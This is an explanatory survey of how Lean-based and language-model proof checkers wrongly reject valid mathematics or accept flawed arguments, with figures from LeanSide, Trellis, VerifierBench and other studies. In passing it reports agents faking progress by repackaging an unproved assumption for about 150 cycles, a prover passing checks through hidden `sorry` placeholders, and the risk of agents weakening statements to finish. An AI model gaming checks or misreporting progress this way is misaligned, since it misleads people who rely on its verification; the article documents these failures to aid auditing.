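How a system reports a failure determines whether an unresolved proof becomes a false rejection. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) presents a tutor that checks students' prose proofs in Lean. A language model translates each step into a Lean tactic and appends it to the earlier steps, and Lean compiles the result. If the only error is unsolved goals, the tutor treats the step as correct, since a half-finished proof always has unsolved goals. It treats any other error as the student's mistake and stops there, even if the error comes from an unknown tactic or a stray identifier that the model wrote.

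This rule could produce many false rejections, because translation was unreliable. Patel and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small model, on 150 correct proofs in elementary arithmetic. With an instructor's solution in the prompt, the model produced the expected tactic for 57% of steps but got every step right in only 18% of proofs. When it translated whole proofs at once, 50 of the 150 compiled to the end. Neither figure is the tutor's FRR, because the matching test is strict and a wrong tactic can compile without an error, in which case the tutor would not blame the student.

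Patel and colleagues say translation errors can cause false alarms, but report that spot checks did not find this to be a big problem. They evaluated the tutor's feedback on flawed proofs and left out mistranslated ones, so the evaluation could not measure how often the tutor faults correct work. The reference solution may also have favored conventional answers. When it did not contain the right tactic, the translator succeeded 32% of the time, and about half of the translator's wrong translations copied a tactic from the reference solution.

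### LeanSide: 56 correct student proofs

Several of the same researchers then built a larger system, which Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe in *LeanSide*. It handles a student's proof in four stages:

1. A preprocessor resolves ambiguous references and splits the text into small units. It labels each unit as an assertion, which claims something new, or a declaration, which introduces a variable, states a goal or repeats a known fact.
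2. A scaffolder turns each assertion into its own Lean lemma, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
3. A prover tries to prove each lemma, using Lean's error messages to revise its code until it succeeds or reaches a limit. If it proves them all, a second component tries to assemble them into a proof of the theorem.
4. An informalizer translates the Lean statements and error messages back into prose. It never sees the student's text, so the feedback reflects what Lean checked.

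Unlike in LeanTutor, an elaboration error leads to another try instead of a verdict, because the scaffolder writes the statement before the prover attempts it. But when the prover reaches its limit, the system still shows the student an error message without trying to disprove the step, so it reports an unresolved step as faulty.

To keep feedback quick, Guo and colleagues used fast models and gave them a library of ready-made lemmas. Some lemmas correspond to items in the grading rubric, and others cover small facts that students need not write out. They tested the library on full-credit answers from earlier exams and added lemmas where the prover failed. If the assembled proof needs more than two rubric lemmas, the system marks the student's proof incomplete because the library has supplied too much of the argument.

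The team used LeanSide in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course and analyzed sessions in which 23 participants submitted 137 proofs. Two researchers who knew the course judged the proofs, and the instructor settled disagreements. They found 56 proofs fully correct, 57 with at least one wrong step, and 24 incomplete but without wrong steps. Of the 56 correct proofs, LeanSide accepted 41, marked 11 as containing an error, and 4 as incomplete. Its false rejection rate was 15/56, or 27%, with a Wilson interval from 17% to 40%.

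That interval is probably too narrow, because many of the proofs came from the same students. Resubmissions may also have raised the rate. In 11 of the 87 revisions that Guo and colleagues coded, students doubted the feedback and either submitted the same proof again or added detail for the prover. One correct argument could therefore count as several rejections, whereas a student whose proof passed had no reason to resubmit it.

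The review of individual steps gives much lower rates:

| Steps | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total judged by the experts | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 | 22 |
| Translated faithfully | 1,020 | 95 |
| Translated faithfully but misjudged by the system | 40 | 1 |

LeanSide rejected 40 of 1,020 faithfully translated correct steps, or 4%. The proofs averaged about 8.5 steps. If wrong rejections were independent across steps, about 29% of correct proofs of that length would contain at least one. The observed share was 20% (11 of 56), so wrong rejections may cluster in particular proofs, which would fit the causes Guo and colleagues describe.

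One cause of these rejections is the translation into formal language. Students often leave out the types or dimensions of new variables. A student who writes $P = U\Sigma V$ in a problem on the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into three others, expects the reader to know that the letters stand for matrices. The scaffolder might declare them as real numbers, which makes the step fail. Guo and colleagues counted such cases as wrong verdicts but note that they could have classed them as unfaithful translations. An unfaithful translation of one step can also prevent later steps from verifying, even if those steps are correct and well translated.

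The other main cause is that the prover sometimes failed on a valid claim at the student's level of detail because the lemma it needed was missing. This happened when a student used an uncommon strategy that nobody had tested while building the library, or stated a true fact that was irrelevant to the expected solutions. Some students took the resulting error to mean that the fact was false. Guo and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 steps each cause accounts for. The four proofs marked incomplete also look like failures of detail, because a proof gets that verdict when the assembler cannot join the student's steps or needs too many rubric lemmas to join them.

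The experts followed the grading rubric and marked a mathematically valid step as wrong if it had the wrong level of detail. If they had judged only mathematical validity, more proofs would have counted as correct, and LeanSide's false rejection rate would probably have been higher.

Flawed proofs rarely passed. Of the 95 wrong steps that LeanSide translated faithfully, only one passed, because the preprocessor had labeled it as a repeated fact, which the system does not verify. The 22 wrong steps that it translated unfaithfully are more worrying. In 12 of these, the student had made a small error, such as omitting a transpose, and the scaffolder corrected it because the statement would not compile otherwise.

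Even if LeanSide rejected all 81 flawed or unfinished proofs, 15 of its 96 rejections, or about one in six, were of correct proofs. The students were good at spotting these mistaken rejections. Their judgments matched the experts' on 99% of the inaccurate feedback, often because a single step is easy to check by hand.

The 27% figure is hard to apply to other settings. The system had lemmas prepared for these particular questions, and Guo and colleagues report that their modules work more reliably in linear algebra than elsewhere. But they chose speed over proving power, and they expect stronger provers to reduce false rejections. LeanSide's feedback also depended partly on chance. When one student submitted an unfinished proof whose steps had all passed, the assembler failed with a confusing error about a "conjugate transpose". The student resubmitted the same text, and the assembler succeeded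 and LeanSide gave a useful hint about how to continue.

### The case for reading a failure as a gap

*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) defines a rigorous proof as one whose every step a person could routinely elaborate to any level of detail. If this definition is right, the failures in LeanSide and *MathAdv* mostly occur because the prover stops at a step it should have broken into smaller ones. By the same definition, a step that nobody can elaborate despite serious attempts was probably not rigorous.

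Pegden built a system called Trellis on this idea. It keeps a network of definitions and lemmas, each written in both prose and Lean. When a language-model agent cannot prove a lemma in Lean, it may add smaller lemmas to support it, and separate agents check each addition in three ways. The new lemma must contribute to the paper's argument, its Lean statement must match its prose, and its prose proof must be checkable line by line unless Lean has already accepted a formal one. The first check exists because agents in earlier experiments gave a false appearance of progress. In one case, they renamed and repackaged the same unproved assumption for about 150 cycles.

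Trellis's main test was a recent paper by Domagoj Bradač on Ramsey numbers, which concern the patterns that every sufficiently large graph must contain. Trellis formalized all five target theorems in about two days, using roughly a third of the weekly allowance on a ChatGPT Pro subscription. The prose proofs grew from about 3,700 words in the paper to 15,196 in Trellis's final network. Trellis never needed its procedure for authorized departures from a paper's argument, which exists partly to handle errors in the original. A general-purpose model with no special training in formalization did all the work.

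This is good evidence that failing to formalize an argument at one level of detail tells us little about whether the argument is correct. A prover that had to take Bradač's steps as written would probably have rejected many of them. But Pegden reports only two completed papers, both in Ramsey theory, and gives no failure rate. The first also needed a human operator to direct another agent through the final repairs, though the operator supplied no mathematics. He also concedes that the method depends on the available library. A proof that cites the Bishop–Gromov inequality may be rigorous, but elaborating every step in Lean would require formalizing the inequality first.

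The Bradač run also shows that a rule treating twenty cycles without progress as a sign of a gap can reject a correct paper. The number of completed milestones did not rise from cycle 80 to cycle 101 of 140. An auditing agent then studied the stalled part and advised on a way forward, and the run later finished.

### Evidence that separates a gap from a tool failure

A Lean proof of a step's negation is the most direct evidence against the step, but only if the Lean statement translates the step faithfully. A correct matrix identity, for example, may well become false when mistranslated as a claim about real numbers. If neither the step nor its negation has a proof, other observations can help in judging the step.

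When a formal proof fails at one step, repeatedly splitting that step into smaller ones can help show why. If the difficulty shrinks to a published theorem that Mathlib lacks, the fault lies with the library. To test this, one can add the theorem as an explicit assumption and try again. If the step then goes through, the argument is sound as long as the theorem is. If each split instead leaves the same unproved claim under a new name, there may be a real gap, or the agents may only be repackaging the problem. A prose proof of that claim, checked by a person, would settle which.

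If a prover fails on a step once and Lean accepts a proof of the same faithful statement on the next run, the first failure came from the prover, not a gap in the step. A step that fails with several provers, larger search budgets and independently written translations is more likely to have a gap, although the provers may all lack the same lemma.

To estimate how often failed steps are mathematically sound, experts can judge a sample of them without knowing Lean's verdict. LeanPRM's audit of failed steps addresses the same question. The share of failures that are sound shows how reliably a failure indicates a mathematical error for that system and that kind of proof.

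Suppose that 95 of every 100 published proofs are valid, and that a formal route rejects every flawed proof along with 27% of the valid ones, as LeanSide did with its students' proofs. It would reject about 25 valid proofs and 5 flawed ones, so five out of six rejections would be wrong. If patient elaboration lowered the false rejection rate to 2%, the route would reject about 2 valid proofs and 5 flawed ones, and most rejections would reflect real gaps. Whether Trellis comes close to 2% is unknown. To find out, someone would have to run it on papers whose proofs experts have already checked closely and count the ones it never finishes.

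## Wrong arguments that the formal route accepts

LeanSide accepted almost none of the wrong steps that it translated faithfully. This fits the formal route's reputation for rarely accepting bad mathematics, but that reputation holds only for arguments that reach the kernel with their meaning unchanged. A wrong argument can still be accepted if the formal statement differs from the informal one, if the prover finds its own proof instead of checking the flawed one, or if someone mistakes an incomplete check for a full one.

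### Formal statements that are too weak

Let $I$ be an informal theorem and $F$ its formal translation. A Lean proof establishes $F$, so it supports $I$ only if $F$ implies $I$. Many mistranslations make $F$ false, and these do not cause false acceptances because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. The case ends as unresolved or refuted, so a valid argument for $I$ may fail to be accepted. The risk of false acceptance comes from translations that are true but too weak to imply $I$.

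| Change in translation | Effect on the formal statement | What a Lean proof of it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption added | Weaker | The theorem where the extra assumption holds |
| Assumptions contradict each other | Vacuous | Nothing about the theorem |
| Part of the conclusion dropped | Weaker | The part that remains |
| Domain narrowed | Weaker | The cases in the smaller domain |
| Assumption dropped or domain widened | Stronger, and often false | The whole theorem, if a proof exists |

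Dropping an assumption is less dangerous than adding one, because a Lean proof of the stronger statement also proves the original. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) cite an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The exercise is true without this assumption, which they describe as required, because the axiom of choice implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement.

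Lean's arithmetic can also turn a false claim into a true one. Subtraction on `Nat` stops at zero, so Lean evaluates $2 - 3$ as 0 and accepts a one-line proof that the difference of any two natural numbers is at least 0:

```
example (a b : Nat) : a - b ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense can see a proof of something false. Lean also defines division by zero as zero, and by default it can turn a mistyped variable name into a new variable without reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching that feature off when models write the statements.

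### Translations that compile but change the theorem

Compilation catches few of these errors. *Beyond Compilation* measures how many remain, using 227 statements from four university textbooks that contain no Lean code. Eight systems translated the statements into Lean. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as critics of the translations, not of proofs. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both critics gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The share of statements whose translations compiled exceeded the share accepted by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the system. An agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search the library and read Lean's error messages had the largest gap. Of its translations, 198 compiled but only 131 were accepted.

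Three reviewers who did not know the verdicts then read all 67 of the agent's rejected translations. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. An expert who read 70 accepted translations found 67 of them faithful. If that sample is typical, about 6 of the 131 accepted translations are unfaithful, and about 60 of the 198 compiling translations (30%) don't match the textbook. The critics' FAR and FRR would then both be about 9%.

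The critics also agreed with the reviewers' majority on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from the company Harmonic. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only six of Aristotle's compiling translations were unfaithful. The critics accepted two of those six, a false acceptance rate of 33% with a Wilson interval from 10% to 70%. The reviewers were also an imperfect standard, since pairs of them agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases.

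Giving a model Lean's error messages increases both the number of compiling translations that critics accept and the number they reject. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 statements, of which the critics accepted 45. With error messages alone, it compiled 203 and the critics accepted 127, so the number of compiling but rejected translations rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. Among the four configurations with error messages, the accepted share fell from 82.9% for runs of one or two steps to 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably also take more steps, so the editing may not explain all of that drop.

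One of the agent's confirmed errors concerns when an analytic function $g$ has a logarithm. The textbook requires that $g$ is never zero and that it sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition never uses the loop, so it always holds. This reduces the theorem to the claim that every nonvanishing $g$ has a logarithm, which no prover could prove because it is false for $g(z) = z$ on the plane without the origin.

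Each translation in this experiment also ends in `sorry` instead of a proof. The gap therefore shows how often a pipeline starts from the wrong statement, which is an upper limit on how often this kind of error leads to a false acceptance.

### Rejections that were the critic's mistake

The same experiment had very different results for two newer models. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only critic, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. It rejected 54 of their compiling translations, the same 54 as in the previous section. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these rejections with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the reviews. They attributed only 4 rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the critic, 11 to defective textbook statements,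 and 7 to both a critic mistake and a defective statement.

Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and the reviewers missed about one error in six when tested on translations that people had already judged. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent, and GPT-5.2 had given the two translations in each pair different grades. In one pair, the translations were nearly identical but got 10 and 2.

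The likely explanation is that the share of the critic's rejections that are real errors (its precision) depends on how many errors there are to find. If the critic wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are when 1% are unfaithful. A study that counts every rejection as a translation error will therefore overstate the problem more as translators improve. However, nobody reviewed the two newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the number of false acceptances among them is unknown.

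### Proved theorems that fall short of the textbook

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring false acceptance because most of the audited statements had finished Lean proofs. An agent worked through a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. It stated 96 of the book's 175 definitions and theorems in Lean and fully completed 84. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then compared 95 Lean statements with the text, mainly to check whether each one implied the textbook's version, which is the test that matters for acceptance. It judged that 40 (42%) did not.

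Two of the researchers rechecked 20 of these verdicts. They agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten failures. In both disagreements, the judge had misread a standard Mathlib convention. If that error rate holds for the other failed statements, the share that falls short is closer to 34%.

The confirmed failures match the weaker rows of the table above. One textbook definition introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. The Lean versions of several theorems add assumptions that the book does not make. Another result holds for matrices of every size $n$, but the agent proved it only for $n = 1$ to 7, in seven separate theorems. Even if all seven proofs are correct, they don't establish the result for larger matrices.

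Meek and colleagues ran the same audit on two other published formalizations. The judge found divergences in 25% of statements in M2F, a project mostly on analysis, and 18% in RepoProver, which formalizes a combinatorics textbook. The M2F figure is hard to interpret because nearly all of its statements were compared with M2F's own descriptions of them, so an error in a description would go unnoticed. RepoProver's code adds no axioms and uses `sorry` only five times, all to mark exercises, so counting placeholders and axioms would reveal almost no problems. Meek and colleagues suggest that better library coverage explains RepoProver's lower rate, which is plausible, but the projects also used different agents and books.

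### Defects in benchmarks

Errors of this kind also appear in the benchmarks used to compare provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which are backed by machine-checkable evidence of a serious fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of the 398 are uses of `axiom` or `sorry` in ProverBench. Many of the versions share the same problems, and an ordinary warning may be harmless, so these figures are not error rates.

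A prover's score falls when formal statements are false and rises when they are too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults, and two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, lowered the provers' success rates. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also mention problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. Its formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and people noticed this only after the prover Aristotle had found a trivial proof.

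### Numerical and vacuity checks

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, add two mechanical tests to the judgment of language models. One samples points from the domain of a formal identity and compares the two sides numerically. The other looks for vacuous theorems by replacing the conclusion of a finished proof with an arbitrary proposition and compiling it again. In this small example, the assumption can never hold:

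```
example (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The proof still compiles if we replace `n = 7` with any other claim, so it doesn't depend on the conclusion. The proof about even numbers in the first section would stop compiling after such a change, as it should, because it builds a specific number for a specific equation.

The test came from a real case, a formula for the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The reference work lists these zeros by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all the zeros in one quadrant of the complex plane, ordered by increasing real part. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and any statement could be proved from them. Lean accepted the proof, and every language-model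 judge in the comparison accepted the translation.

Mei and Douglas report an accepted-error rate, which is one minus precision. Their counts also give the FAR and FRR:

| Dataset and method | Accepted statements that are wrong | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions, all checks | 4.8% | 1.7% | 45.1% |
| Special functions, GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| *Beyond Compilation* data, all checks | 1.9% | 2.8% | 38.4% |
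| *Beyond Compilation* data, GPT-5.5 alone | 4.4% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet, all checks | 9.2% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| ProofNet, GPT-5.5 alone | 14.8% | 12.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks accepted fewer wrong statements on every dataset, but they also rejected more statements labeled correct. Some of those rejections were justified. In the *Beyond Compilation* data, an earlier release with 400 items, experts found defects in 61 statements labeled correct, of which 18 were translation errors and 43 were errors in the source. All 41 statements that the numerical check flagged despite a "correct" label were defective. One was a faithful translation of a false bound on Taylor approximations, which fails for $e^z$, and every language-model judge had accepted it as faithful.

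Neither mechanical check covers everything. Sampling can miss a domain that is slightly too small, and many statements, such as those about limits, contain nothing it can evaluate. The full vacuity test needs a finished proof, and it would pass a theorem with contradictory assumptions if the proof happened not to use the contradiction.

### False statements and stubborn placeholders

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to write about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, while people planned the proofs. By constructing counterexamples, they found three false statements that had survived several rounds of the model's own review. One bounded an integral from above by the area of a rectangle, which is valid only if the function is monotonic over the interval.

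Zhang and colleagues describe a successful proof of a misformalized statement as the most dangerous failure they encountered. In these three cases, however, the agent never finished a proof, but kept reporting `sorry` and proposing larger rewrites. The kernel worked correctly, and the result was wasted work. But an agent under pressure to finish may add an assumption that makes the false statement provable, turning it into one of the weak statements described above. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

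### Proofs that repair the argument

A prover that finds its own proof can hide a flaw in the prose, as with the student who used $k$ twice. A translator might even copy the student's two uses of $k$ directly into Lean:

```
example {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk'⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨(m + n) / 2, by omega⟩
```

Lean treats the second `k` as a new variable, so the file doesn't repeat the student's mistake. The last line proves the theorem without the student's $4k$. The file follows the student's argument closely enough that a quick reader might think it checks the argument. The proof would have failed if the last line had used the student's own number, $2k$.

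One way to detect whether a formal proof has replaced the textbook's argument is to compare the results that each proof uses. Meek and colleagues listed the places where a textbook result depends on an earlier one, and checked whether the Lean proof refers to the formal version of that earlier result. It did in fewer than half of the cases (16 of 33 in their own project and 1,164 of 2,557 in RepoProver). But when they inspected 30 of the missing references, they found that in 24 cases a Mathlib lemma did the same job, in 2 the argument didn't need the citation, and in 4 the proof took a different route. A missing reference is therefore a weak sign of a replaced argument. These counts also don't measure how often provers repair flawed arguments, since a proof by another route doesn't imply that the textbook's route was wrong.

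People can also repair a theorem's statement on purpose when they formalize it. Zhang and colleagues note that textbook versions of Dudley's theorem, which bounds the expected maximum of a random process, often omit integrability assumptions. Their Lean version includes them, which improves on the textbook result, but readers of a report saying only that Lean had verified the textbook theorem would not learn of the correction.

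Silently repairing a flawed argument during formalization does no harm to a reader judging only the theorem, but it can mislead a researcher who reuses one of the argument's intermediate claims. Checking the argument itself requires a faithful formal statement of each prose step, as in LeanSide, and a final proof that uses those statements.

### Incomplete checks

A green check mark or a successful compilation does not always mean that a proof has passed a full kernel check. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled in their experiments. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems, the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B seemed to solve 13 problems with 32 attempts per problem and 18 with 128. The axiom lists showed that some of these proofs depended on a hidden `sorry`, which a text search had missed, and the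 real totals were 9 and 10. When the same model was used in a tree search, the check reduced the totals from 27 to 16 and from 44 to 25, so over 40% of those apparent successes were invalid.

They found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The evidence here shows only one model doing so, but that is enough reason to check them all.

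A careful audit covers the following:

1. **The statement.** Compare the proved theorem, and every definition it uses, with a version that a person has read.
2. **The axioms.** List the axioms behind the final theorem and allow only Lean's three standard ones. A clean list is strong evidence but has failed before. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, posted a contradiction whose axiom list was empty.
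3. **The imported files.** Look for axioms and placeholders there too. A prover can cite a problem statement that ends in `sorry` as if it were a theorem, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword for unsolved problems.
4. **Compiled computation.** Reject `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and so requires trust in the whole compiler.
5. **A fresh kernel check.** Replay the proof from the beginning. As a discussion in the Lean community points out, Lean can reload saved results without checking them again.
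6. **A second kernel.** Run an independent checker as well, and keep both up to date.
7. **The versions.** Record which releases of Lean and Mathlib were used, since an old release may contain a known bug.

The last two items matter because kernels have bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the proof-assistant blog Machine Logic, notes that developers have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. Lean's release notes record several such bugs from 2026. The table combines the notes for versions 4.32.1, 4.32.2, 4.33.0 and 4.33.1.

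| Release with the fix | Fault | Which other checks it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (July 22) | Kernel bug, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| 4.32.2 (July 28) | Kernel skipped part of a type check | Comparator was affected; the independent kernel nanoda did not share the bug |
| 4.33.0 | Several kernel bugs | Some also affected comparator |
| 4.33.1 | Memory error in Lean's runtime, and errors in an older arithmetic library | Kernels that do not use these components were not affected |

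In some of these cases, a deliberately crafted program could make Lean accept a false theorem. The bug fixed in 4.32.2 became widely known through a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The file passed Lean's kernel and also a week-old version of nanoda, because nanoda had an unrelated bug. A postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, attributes the fault to the implementation and not to Lean's logic. The case shows that a second kernel adds protection only to the extent that its bugs differ from the first's, and that an attacker can look for one bug in each.

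Faults can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a bug in a text-handling function.

### How far soundness holds

Lean's checking of a formal statement is nearly as sound as people expect. Most known kernel bugs take deliberate effort to exploit, so they matter little to a mathematician who formalizes her own work and more to anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted model. The chance of falsely accepting the informal theorem depends mainly on its translation into Lean, and proof search can increase that chance.

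Suppose that a system translates 100 informal theorems into Lean, and that 70 translations are faithful, 15 are too weak and 15 are false. The prover proves 40% of the faithful statements and 80% of the weak ones, which are easier. Lean therefore accepts proofs of 28 faithful statements and 12 weak ones. It accepts no proofs of the false statements because its kernel is sound. But 30% of the accepted proofs do not prove the original theorem, although only 15% of the translations were too weak.

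If a critic rejects 90% of the weak translations and 10% of the faithful ones before the proof search, Lean accepts proofs of about 25 faithful statements and one weak one, so the share of misleading proofs falls below 5%. The reliability of the result then depends on the critic. A person can reduce the risk further by reading the formal statement, which takes much less time than reading the proof if the statement uses only standard definitions. If a project introduces its own definitions, the person has to read those too, and some of the errors in the numerical-analysis textbook were in the definitions.

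## How often model critics accept flawed proofs and reject valid ones

A model critic judges the author's argument, so unlike a prover it can't replace a flawed proof with a sound one. Its reliability depends on how well it reads that argument. In VerifierBench, a mid-2026 test, every critic accepted at least a quarter of the flawed proofs. The four critics that hardly ever rejected a valid proof accepted at least half of the flawed ones.

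### Verdicts on 888 university-level proofs

VerifierBench is the half of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics. Kong and colleagues took problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest, and had language models write proofs. Experts with PhD-level training labeled 888 of the proofs. Each critic received the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It was instructed to accept unusual methods, to count a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it, and to judge gaps conservatively. The table gives false acceptance rates (FAR) and false rejection rates (FRR) calculated from the published scores, which average four readings of each proof.

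| Critic | FAR | FRR | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 26.2% | 21.6% | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 68.9 | 58.5 |
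| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 61.3% | 4.8% | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The critics differ mostly in how lenient they are. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reject about one valid proof in five and accept somewhat more than one flawed proof in four. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects almost no valid proofs but accepts most of the flawed ones. Leniency doesn't explain a few of the differences. For example, GPT-5.2 makes both errors more often than GLM-5.2.

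GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 112 flawed proofs, which implies about 420 flawed proofs in total, a little under half of the set. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.5's false acceptance rate is 23% to 31%, so the test is too small to distinguish it from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table also omits the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose Lean translations came up in the previous section.

A lenient critic's verdict is much more informative when it rejects a proof than when it accepts one. By the odds formula given earlier, acceptance by Claude Opus 4.8 multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by only about 1.6, while rejection multiplies the odds that it is flawed by about 10.5. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding factors are about 3 and 3.5. If half the proofs are flawed, about 91% of the proofs that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects are flawed, compared with about 78% of those that GPT-5.5 rejects.

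Skill at writing proofs helps a model with only part of the critic's task. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5 on writing proofs for undergraduate problems at its highest effort setting and 53.3 one setting lower, but its error rates as a critic were almost the same at both. Kong and colleagues also compared the two skills across the 11 critics on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs scored higher at rejecting flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 was the best prover on these problems, but it rejected 47% of the valid proofs it judged. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 46 valid proofs, which gives an interval of 33% to 61% for that rate. Even the low end is well above its false rejection rate of 21% on the full set.

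### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues also checked the reasons behind each verdict. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each critic's written objections with the expert's notes. It gives one of four scores:

- 1 if the critic found the first fatal error and every smaller error before it, with sound reasons and no significant false objection. Accepting a valid proof also earns 1.
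- 0.75 if the critic found the fatal error but missed smaller ones, or added a few minor false objections.
- 0.5 if the critic rejected a flawed proof but missed the fatal error, or buried it among false objections.
- 0 if the verdict was wrong.

This scoring lowers the critics' average score on flawed proofs by 12.3 points and their balanced F1 by 9.0. GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs falls from 73.3 to 55.1. A rejection for a wrong reason still earns half credit, so 55.1 is not the percentage of flawed proofs that it rejected for the right reason. Its correct rejections earned 0.75 on average, so up to about half of them may have missed the fatal error. They would earn the same average if all of them found the fatal error but were imperfect on the details.

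Claude Opus 4.8's correct rejections scored 0.92 on average, the highest of the 11. It rejects few proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them usually match the expert's.

The scoring model compares a critic's findings with the expert's notes and is not allowed to regrade the proof, so a critic loses credit if it finds a real error that the expert overlooked. Human reviewers agreed with the scoring model's assessments 96.7% of the time, which measures how well it matched the texts but not whether the expert's notes were complete.

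### Hard cases and strict labels

Kong and colleagues tried to remove easy-to-judge proofs by keeping only those on which repeated verdicts by Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small open model, varied. They also dropped problems whose proofs it consistently called correct. The error rates in the table therefore describe hard cases. The same critics would probably do better on an ordinary batch of model-written proofs, which would include many that are obviously right or wrong.

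The size of that difference is unknown, and the rates vary a lot even within the set. GPT-5.5's FAR was 20.0% and its FRR was 36.8% on 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues held out for another experiment, compared with 26.7% and 21.1% on all 888. The screening may also have removed some very hard cases, because a flawed proof that the small model accepted every time would have looked as easy as an obviously valid one.

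The labels are also strict, since a proof counts as valid only if the experts found no fatal or recoverable errors. Some of the "flawed" proofs that critics accepted may therefore have needed only a small repair. Of GPT-5.5's 112 false acceptances, 11 were proofs that cited the wrong earlier step for an otherwise correct claim. Without those 11, its FAR would be about 25%.

The labels may also be biased because annotators could see assessments written by models. They were told not to trust these assessments by default, but if the assessments influenced them anyway, the labels would agree with models too often and the measured error rates would be too low.

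### Grading with a detailed rubric

A detailed rubric should help critics that miss flaws because they haven't been told what a correct proof needs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gave seven critics a separate rubric for each of 272 university-level problems. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, which 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Proofs graded 0.9 or higher count as accepted. This standard is looser than VerifierBench's because 0.9 allows one small oversight.

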